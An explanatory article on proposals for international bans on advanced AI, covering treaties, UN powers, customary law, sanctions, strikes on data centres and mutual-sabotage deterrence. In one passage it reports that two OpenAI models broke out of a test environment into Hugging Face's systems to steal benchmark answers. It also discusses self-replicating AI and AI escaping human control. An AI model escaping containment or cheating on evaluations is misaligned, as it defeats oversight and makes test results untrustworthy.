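# Whether international law can ban or restrict advanced AI development, and whether it is too late

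## What a ban would cover and what critics mean by "too late"

Proposals to ban or restrict advanced AI call on governments to prohibit or limit the development of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, by treaty or national law. "Advanced AI", also called "frontier AI", covers today's leading systems and the successors companies plan. Superintelligence is a narrower target, meaning AI substantially better than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. There is no agreement that any such system exists. Campaigners, scientists and some legislators support these bans or restrictions. Some critics think limits are harmful or needless, but many argue instead that models, chips and know-how have already spread too far for any prohibition to hold.

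What a law could restrict depends partly on how AI models are made and used. A model consists of weights, billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. During training, a computer runs huge amounts of text through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Inference is the use of the finished model. When someone types a question, chips compute an answer from the weights, which no longer change.

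Developers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates training compute, the total arithmetic of the training run, at six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs roughly 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference takes about two operations per weight per token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The training run uses as much compute as about 30 billion such answers. At two bytes each, the weights take up 200 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

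Making a model costs far more than copying one. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish open-weight models, whose files anyone may download, run and train further. Because training is expensive, some proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

A ban, or prohibition, outlaws the development of a defined kind of AI. A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. A restriction is any binding limit short of a ban, such as a licensing requirement, a cap on size or a duty to accept monitoring.

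### Who asks for what

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly gathered in New York. More than 200 prominent figures had signed it, according to AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), and the campaign has since listed over 300, and more than 90 organisations. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and senior Chinese academics such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. They want governments to agree on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organisers define a red line as a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances.

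They do not specify exactly what the lines would prohibit. The organisers give ten examples but say the campaign does not focus on endorsing any of them, since scientists and diplomats would have to work out the definitions. Only two of the ten would stop anyone from *developing* a kind of AI. One covers systems able to replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and the other covers systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them. The other eight concern use, deployment or release, such as AI in charge of nuclear launches, mass surveillance and undisclosed impersonation of humans, so a government could accept them without restricting the training of AI.

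The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which followed on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the project has "strong public buy-in". Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* counted more than 800 public figures among the signatories at launch. One later count found 71,390 signatures in total, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories span an unusually wide political range, from Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

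People disagree about what to call this demand. *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), calls it a moratorium. The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the demand, as saying it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. By the definitions above, it is a moratorium that ends when two conditions are met. It could last indefinitely, because nobody has specified who would certify that they have been met.

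What the ban would cover is also unsettled. The statement's preamble refers to AI that outperforms all humans on *essentially all* cognitive tasks, while Hardin's announcement refers to *most* cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at 60 percent of tasks would fall under the second wording but not the first. Neither wording gives a regulator a test to apply before a training run begins. There is also no measure of "public buy-in". The institute published a poll in which 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, but it polled only Americans, and the statement doesn't specify which public it means.

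The statement also does not choose between a treaty and national law. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former UK Defence Secretary who signed the statement, proposes that Britain first ban superintelligence domestically and then assemble a coalition of states to ban it globally.

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, comes from people inside the companies and is a much more modest proposal. Its signers want the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they do not ask any company to slow down now. They are turning to the government because the companies are in competition and "no single lab can afford to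 pull the brake alone", as Axios put it in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list as of launch day, with 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi passed on a rough tally that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff had signed, using LinkedIn figures for the size of each staff.

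The letter does not specify how much "pacing" would slow development, what would trigger it or who would decide. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Yet one signer, Micah Carroll of OpenAI, wrote alongside his signature that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction, accused the letter's drafters of soft-pedalling. thezvi defended the ambiguity as deliberate and said it made so many signatures possible.

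### The end-of-2026 deadline

As of December 2026, governments are not on course to meet the red-lines deadline. The organisers had also named two lesser goals for the end of the year: a General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement launching talks on a binding treaty. Diplomats have produced a good deal of text in 2026, but the main results meet neither goal.

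António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, listed red lines among four priorities at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July, IISD reported. Participants in a Geneva session on red lines were still asking for a shared understanding of what the term means, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*. In November, a group of governments and seven companies backed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its listed areas of consensus are a predictable regulatory framework, rigorous evaluation, and quick results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. None of these is a prohibition, and the French communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted. Two weeks later, in Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according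 to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That puts the target in late 2027.

The General Assembly's economic committee passed an AI resolution in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Russia drafted the resolution, and its themes are access to the technology and the danger of monopoly, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

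States have already taken up two of the campaign's examples, autonomous weapons and nuclear command. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that states discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in November gave themselves two more years, and that the eventual rules may be optional. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel objected, and the forum works by consensus. Efforts on nuclear command have gone somewhat better. OKDiario's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026) reported that the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for keeping humans in control of it. That vote is the closest states have come to agreeing on a red line in either area, but such resolutions are only recommendations and have no enforcement.

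### Five versions of "too late"

Supporters of a ban use "too late" to warn that time is running out. The phrase appears in Browne's title, and the signatories of the red-lines call want action "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". Critics say it is already too late, and they mean at least five different things by that.

1. Dangerous models already exist, and nobody can recall them. Mohamed Chebaro, a British-Lebanese journalist writing in Arab News in September 2026, wondered whether the developers' alarm was "a wake-up call that has come too late" and whether people might end up victims "of the machines that have already been built". He put it as a question. The July incident that preceded "Pacing the Frontier" shows what kind of danger people have in mind: two OpenAI models, one of them already released, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the model-hosting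 company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a benchmark.

2. The ingredients have spread. The columnist behind Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) argued that after a Western ban "Research wouldn't stop" but would move to less regulated countries, and that criminals might build their own versions from "leaked code or underground labs".

3. Nobody could detect violations. The same columnist expects states such as North Korea or Iran to pursue superintelligence covertly. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" concede part of the premise when they write that the world today lacks the tools to pace AI, though they take it as a reason to build them.

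4. The leading states will not agree. Chebaro again: "One country's slowdown is another's chance to catch up." He calls a multilateral agreement on hard limits far-fetched. Mint reports the objection that a pause would not last because the US and China "desperately fear falling behind each other". American officials have supplied the critics with material. When the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the US diplomat Lauren Lovelace said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", AP (2026) reported.

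5. Law moves more slowly than AI. The Mindplex columnist recalls the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 2023, which urged a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The companies went on releasing stronger ones and no government imposed the pause. Brazil's ambassador Federico Meyer complained after the autonomous-weapons talks that technology was outrunning diplomacy, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Guterres gave a similar warning in July, in UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026).

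Meyer and Guterres both want binding rules on autonomous weapons, so a person can accept the fifth version's premise without being a critic. The first two versions become stronger as more files are copied and more data centres are built, but the fourth depends on what governments want, which can change.

"Too late" is a separate objection from "unwise" and "unnecessary", though writers mix them. A rough test is whether the speaker would have supported the same ban ten years earlier. The Mindplex columnist would not have, because he thinks the only protection against a bad superintelligence is a good one and regards creating such minds as a cosmic duty. He would consider a ban unwise at any date, even without his further points about spread and secrecy. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly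 in September that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and Chebaro quotes him blaming opposition to AI on a "SICK conspiracy". Someone who believes that doesn't need to argue that a ban is too late, because he thinks there was never a good reason for one.

### Recalling systems and preventing them

Much of the dispute depends on the difference between recalling existing AI systems and preventing the development of more capable ones.

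The difficulty of recalling a model depends on where its weights are. Nolan reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and cut off its researchers' access, and that earlier in the summer Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Both companies could do this because they held the files. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page, and a court can punish further distribution, but neither can find every copy or confirm that it has been deleted. Even Anthropic, which warns that people could misuse models for cyber or biological attacks, says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", as Willison records.

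Prevention concerns models that nobody has trained yet, so there is no file to copy. Training one requires chips, electricity, engineers and months of computation, and a law can address any of these. The third and fourth versions concern whether a government would notice a hidden attempt or could trust a rival to hold back. The first version concerns recall. Showing that released weights cannot be retrieved does not show that the next training run cannot be stopped, and stopping that run would not retrieve them. The Statement on Superintelligence calls only for prevention. The examples in the red-lines call mix the two, since several would limit what people do with existing models.

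The tasks are related in one way. "Pacing the Frontier" says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If models already released could do much of the design work for their successors, failing to recall them would also make it harder to prevent the development of more advanced ones. How much harder would depend on whether building those successors still takes a large number of chips.

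## How international law forbids a technology and answers violations

Stopping a training run before it begins requires a rule that binds whoever would carry it out. There is no world legislature to pass such a rule, and governments make most international law by agreeing to it. If 150 countries joined a treaty banning superintelligence, it would not bind the other 43 members of the United Nations, even if every leading developer had its data centres in those countries.

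### From a draft text to a law that binds companies

Delegations first negotiate a treaty's wording, and governments then sign the agreed text. Signing shows that a government intends to join and obliges it not to undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime, but the main duties do not apply yet. To accept those duties, a government must ratify the treaty, a formal act of consent that usually requires approval at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must agree. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it only from the date it enters into force.

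A treaty's drafters decide which ratifications it needs to enter into force, and they can require few or many. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP that would take effect 60 days after the second ratification. Any two countries could bring it into force, but it would bind only those two. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 instead requires ratification by 44 named states, so that it cannot take effect without every nuclear power. Several of the 44, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

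Only states are parties to such treaties. In most countries, a treaty's limit would bind companies only once the government had written it into national law, with an agency to apply it and penalties for ignoring it. The most detailed draft of an AI ban is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. The draft would require member states to prevent the development of superintelligence within their borders and to give a national agency the power to punish forbidden AI research.

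Negotiating a treaty and bringing it into force takes years. American and Soviet negotiators began talks in November 1969 on what became the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. They signed it in May 1972, and it took effect that October, just under three years after the talks opened. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all members except five recognised nuclear powers give up nuclear weapons, took about four and a half years, from the first American draft in August 1965 to March 1970. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) took much longer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counts nine years of intermittent negotiations before the signing in 1991, and the treaty entered into force only in December 1994.

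Suppose governments had opened talks in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking for a six-month pause. At the pace of the ABM Treaty, an agreement would have taken effect in early 2026. At the NPT's pace it would take effect in late 2027, and at START's in 2035. The last two dates support the complaint that law moves more slowly than AI, though much of START's delay was political. The Soviet Union broke off the talks at the end of 1983 for more than a year, and it collapsed soon after the treaty was signed, leaving its strategic weapons in four countries.

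Governments can also save time by applying a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, as Syria did with the Chemical Weapons Convention for a few weeks in 2013, or by letting an agency adjust the treaty's numerical limits without a new round of ratification. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty, the head of a new international agency could lower the limit on training compute immediately if waiting were dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless a majority of a fifteen-member council approved it. A government would then have to accept the new limit even if it had voted against it. That is a lot to ask, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances accepted something similar for chemicals they had already agreed to control.

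### What the United Nations can order without a treaty

The General Assembly can only recommend measures, but the Security Council can order them under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if it determines that a situation threatens international peace. Every UN member must then carry them out, including members that object. A decision takes nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

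The Council normally uses this power on a particular war or government, but in April 2004 it passed Resolution 1540, which is closer to a worldwide statute. A few months earlier, investigators had exposed the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and diplomats had noticed that existing treaties barely covered private smugglers. The resolution requires all states to adopt and enforce laws against non-state actors making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also control related materials and police their borders and exports. The resolution passed seven months after President George W. Bush asked for one in September 2003, and no state had to ratify it.

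A Security Council resolution modeled on Resolution 1540 could order governments to prohibit private companies from training AI models above a certain size, including companies in states that had refused to join any treaty. But Resolution 1540 does not restrict states' own arsenals, and an AI version would not restrict government AI projects either. The five permanent members could also agree easily in 2004 because the resolution restricted terrorists and smugglers. An AI resolution would restrict companies that the United States and China consider national assets, and either country could veto it.

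A Council resolution might be weak even if no permanent member vetoed it. A committee of Council members collects reports on how states carry out Resolution 1540 and arranges help for those that cannot, but it has no power to punish. India objected to fifteen governments legislating for all the others, as did Pakistan, which sat on the Council at the time and voted for the resolution. If the Council tried to legislate again, this time for a commercial technology, it could expect many more objections.

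### Whether states already have a duty to hold back

Customary international law binds states without their signature. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. One of these rules obliges a state to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm in other countries. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farmland across the American border. The International Court of Justice applied a related principle in 1949, when it found Albania liable for failing to warn British warships of mines in Albanian waters.

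The duty is one of diligence. Even when harm occurs, a state has breached the duty only if it failed to take the precautions that could reasonably be expected of it. Greater danger requires greater precautions, and even a small chance of disaster is enough to trigger the duty. The 2001 articles on the subject by the UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, cover risks that include "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that the duty covers greenhouse-gas emissions, where many countries contribute to a harm that nobody can trace to a single source. It also advised that a government can breach its obligations by failing to regulate private companies.

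This reasoning is not hard to extend to AI. A government that let a company build a system with even a modest chance of escaping control, without asking for a risk assessment, would struggle to show that it had been diligent. But the Commission's articles cover harm through physical consequences, and it is unclear how much of the damage an AI system could do abroad would count. Testing and licensing might also be enough to satisfy the duty, so a court that accepted the whole argument could find that a state had regulated too little without finding that it had to prohibit anything. No international court has yet applied the duty to the training of an AI model.

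*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases an obligation to regulate AI partly on human rights law, which protects people against "arbitrary" deprivation of life. It argues that medical research or national defence may be a legitimate reason to develop AI, but that no such aim could justify the work if it unintentionally led to the loss of human control and extinction. Few people would dispute this, but there is disagreement about how probable that result is, and a government that thinks the probability negligible can accept the legal argument and continue developing AI. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main civil rights treaty, refers to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, so a tribunal would have to decide which experts' forecasts were reasonable.

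So existing law gives campaigners grounds to demand oversight, but it does not limit training or set a date for a halt. Its practical value may be that, if careless AI development already breaches customary law, other states have legal remedies against a country that never signed a ban.

### Getting out of a ban

Before joining a treaty, governments will want to know how they could leave it. The general rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which the United States never ratified but accepts in large part as customary law. Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a state may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. North Korea tried to leave one such treaty, the International Covenant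 on Civil and Political Rights, in 1997. The UN replied that it could not do so without the agreement of every other party.

Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that the most likely such change would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. A party would struggle to argue that this change was unforeseen, because everybody now discussing an AI treaty foresees that outsiders might catch up.

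Most arms treaties avoid the problem with an explicit withdrawal clause. Article X of the NPT lets a member withdraw if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state what the events are. (Finke gives the period as six months, as in START and the ABM Treaty.) North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. Finke notes that the UN has never recognised the withdrawal and that no other member has used the clause.

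His paper is about when the limits in an AI ban should be relaxed, a question that drafters of such bans have mostly left open. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to cap training compute but have no technical means of forcing compliance, so a violator would lose little besides its reputation. He calls a condition that raises the cap a "relaxation condition". He looked at eight earlier arrangements on arms and the environment and found that none sets criteria for ending the whole treaty because its purpose has been achieved. They mainly deal with a state that wants to leave early.

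Finke considers several conditions for lifting the cap and finds a flaw in each. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed, and companies would spend the last year preparing to race. A long period without AI incidents would be weak evidence that larger models were safe, and someone who wanted the cap to stay could stage an incident. A council of experts could judge the risk directly, but governments may not accept how it weighs extinction against, say, mass unemployment.

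Finke recommends postponing the question. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would work out what evidence of safety should be required to raise the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This gives considerable power to any government that wants the agreement to end, because it need only refuse to agree. Finke recognises this problem and suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could decide instead.

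A member could also withdraw early, on four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a hypothetical emergency in which a country outside the agreement, until then far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted maximum and starts to build a data centre for them. The members would need to be free to train larger models before that country catches up, so the notice period should be no longer than the construction. The quickest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale data centre is twelve months, according to figures Finke takes from the research group Epoch AI, but one frontier facility was built in about four, and he uses the faster time. About 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier survey had shorter notice periods.

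The number depends on Finke's assumption of a cap so high that a run at the maximum would fill a large American data centre. At the much lower cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in Miotti's draft, about a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete a permitted run in a month, at 40 percent of their rated speed. Preparing a building for a thousand chips takes far less than four months, and many such buildings already exist. Finke acknowledges that smaller facilities would take less time to build. He would also drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

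The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty also allows withdrawal, but a state would gain little by leaving. It must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After it leaves, it can still be attacked if it tries to develop superintelligence. Governments might well decline to join a treaty with these withdrawal terms.

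### Responses short of force

The mildest response to a violation is a protest and a demand for an explanation. Under the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, a majority of the agency's council could order an inspection, and the government would have 24 hours to open the site. These deadlines are short by diplomatic standards and reflect a fear that a prohibited training run could finish before the dispute was resolved.

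Some sanctions need no legal justification. A state is generally free to cut aid, refuse visas or stop selling chips to a country whose behaviour it dislikes, unless it has promised otherwise, for example in a trade agreement. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. A state injured by a violation may also take countermeasures to bring the violator back into compliance. These are acts that would normally be illegal, such as freezing the other government's assets or suspending its airlines' landing rights. They must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not involve force.

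Countermeasures are hard to use against violations of an AI ban for two reasons. In many agreements, the obvious response to a breach is to stop complying too, but a government that answered a forbidden training run with its own would add to the danger it joined the treaty to avoid. Countermeasures are also lawful only against a state that has broken an obligation. A country that never joined the treaty has broken none unless the customary duty to prevent harm already forbids what it is doing, which is why the duty's unsettled status matters. If the duty doesn't apply, the treaty's members are left with retorsion.

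Finke describes proposals to build the response to violations into AI chips. The members would jointly hold cryptographic keys to one another's chips, so that any of them could halt a violator by withholding its key. This would raise few legal problems because every member would have agreed to it beforehand, but nobody has installed such a system.

The UN Security Council can make sanctions binding on all countries. It did so against North Korea from 2006 onwards, with the support of China and Russia. It cannot do the same to a permanent member or to a country that a permanent member protects with its veto. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the North Korean sanctions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, accept that enforcement would depend on power. Their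 proposal, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), begins with an executive council of the United States and China, which would press other countries to join and sanction those that refused. This might work against middling powers, but if the United States or China cheated, only the other could enforce the agreement.

Sabotage lies between sanctions and war, and the law on it is unclear. *Attacking Big Data*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, concludes that most cyber operations against another country's AI, such as poisoning its training data, would probably fall below the threshold of a "use of force". The state responsible would then not need to claim self-defence, but it would still be bound by respect for sovereignty and the ban on coercive intervention, among other rules. The hardest case so far is Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges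 at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant before researchers discovered it in 2010. Many lawyers consider it a use of force, but the Lieber Institute points out that no state has ever claimed that it was.

### Bombing a data centre

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state, with two accepted exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also defend itself against an imminent attack. The classic test dates from the 1840s, when the American statesman Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Far fewer governments accept the use of force against a threat that is not yet imminent. Grimal and Pollard (2023), who defend pre-emptive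 force against some non-imminent threats, describe their position as "highly provocative".

Governments have tried such attacks on nuclear facilities. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which Israel said Iraq would use to make bombs. Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter. The United States voted in favour, and the Council imposed no sanctions. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites, and on 22 June American bombers struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, to stop Iran from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon. Many international lawyers rejected this because Iran had no such weapon and no attack with one was imminent. Defenders replied that Iran and Israel were already in an armed conflict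 and that the strikes were part of that conflict.

The Council did not condemn the 2025 strikes, but that is poor evidence that the rule against preventive force has weakened since 1981, because this time a permanent member had dropped the bombs and could veto any criticism. The two cases do show that a government determined to strike may face few consequences, regardless of the law.

A strike on an AI data centre would be harder to justify than either. Iran had enriched uranium well beyond what its power reactors needed, whereas a large training run looks much the same whether the model will be used to write software or plan a war. And if the fear is that a system will escape its makers' control, the host state is not planning an attack on anyone. Proponents of force answer that it makes no sense to wait until an attack is imminent, because by then a superintelligence would exist and it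 would be too late to stop it. They may be right about the danger, but their argument would require a new legal rule.

The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft nonetheless treats the right as existing law. Its Article XII cites Article 51 and "longstanding precedent" for pre-emptive action. It would authorise members to sabotage projects, seize chips and destroy hardware as a last resort, after measures such as sanctions if time allowed. Members would agree not to regard a justified strike on their territory as aggression. That advance consent might carry some legal weight between them, but the clause also covers countries that never joined, and a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state that is not party to it. Under Article 103 of the Charter, UN members' Charter duties also prevail over their duties under any other treaty. The drafters say they are not well versed in international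 law. Miotti's draft has no such article. Its members would report suspected projects to the Security Council and settle disputes by negotiation.

Even a government with a lawful reason to fight has to choose lawful targets. In March 2026, after attacks damaged Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, lawyers considered whether data centres are lawful targets. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that a commercial data centre may become a military objective if it supports military AI, but that an attacker still has to weigh the harm to civilians and take precautions. It also finds that the public record does not establish that the strikes on Amazon were lawful. Civilian harm can be considerable. Some banks in the Emirates reported outages, and Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) notes that an accidental fire at one data centre in Strasbourg in 2021 took down more than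 3.6 million web pages.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, predict that rival powers will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not the law permits it. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a name modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but under MAIM a state would disable a rival's project before it could succeed.

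Proponents of deterrence argue that a country that alone possessed superintelligence might develop weapons that made its rivals' nuclear forces useless. The rivals could not rely on its promise of restraint, so they would have a strong motive to stop the project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that they would also have the means. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and a few bottlenecks in the chip supply chain could hold up a project for months or years. Knowing this, each government would avoid the projects most likely to provoke the others. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and build ever better successors.

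If a state went ahead anyway, its rivals would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres and perhaps wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make this less dangerous by setting out the steps in advance, discussing where the limits are, building data centres away from cities and letting inspectors in.

Critics have mostly accepted that states have a motive for sabotage but doubted that the mechanism would work. To sabotage the right project at the right time, a state has to know how far its rival has progressed. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it would know this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. Satellites and spies can count chips and data centres, but the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with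 a strong model that owed much to better algorithms. A government relying on such counts might bomb a harmless cloud-computing project or miss a real breakthrough. Worse, each side would know that the other might strike on weak evidence, and so would be tempted to strike first.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the line is in the wrong place. AI systems take over research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. By the time the research was fully automated, there might be almost no time left to respond. MIRI also considers the argument circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody could tell when to carry out the threat.

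Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence has often worked with imprecise thresholds. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has tested them with such an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to notice it and act. The comparison with cyberattacks seems weak, because everyone can see a blackout, whereas a company's move from 80 to 100 percent automated research might be invisible from outside and perhaps disputed inside.

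Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. MIRI points out that developers save copies of a model as it trains and could return to the last good one. Even Stuxnet is thought to have disabled only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. MIRI's analyst reports that in war games between American and Chinese teams, sabotage has slowed both sides without halting either, though he concedes that the sample is small. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from researchers at RAND, the American policy institute. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or its rivals destroy it. If the two outcomes are about equally bad for the state, the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop.

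Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it is imperfect. A determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and other states would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, a situation it calls "dangerously unstable". The first responses to become ineffective would be those least likely to start a war.

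In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence, partly because victims of AI sabotage might not know who had attacked them or be able to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, convincingly on this point, that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. They compare it instead to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison raises a legal problem, because the Charter forbids threats as well as attacks, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. If the strikes on Iran were illegal, an open policy of threatening to bomb data centres would be too. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt once governments grasp the stakes. They also argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war, though no body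 of state practice supports that yet.

They do not offer MAIM as a substitute for agreements. They argue that wary rivals would never accept a halt without some means of detecting and stopping violations, and that the threat of sabotage would push those rivals towards inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of this kind may emerge by default, and notes that states have sabotaged one another's nuclear programmes since the Second World War. Such a regime would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and could disrupt it.

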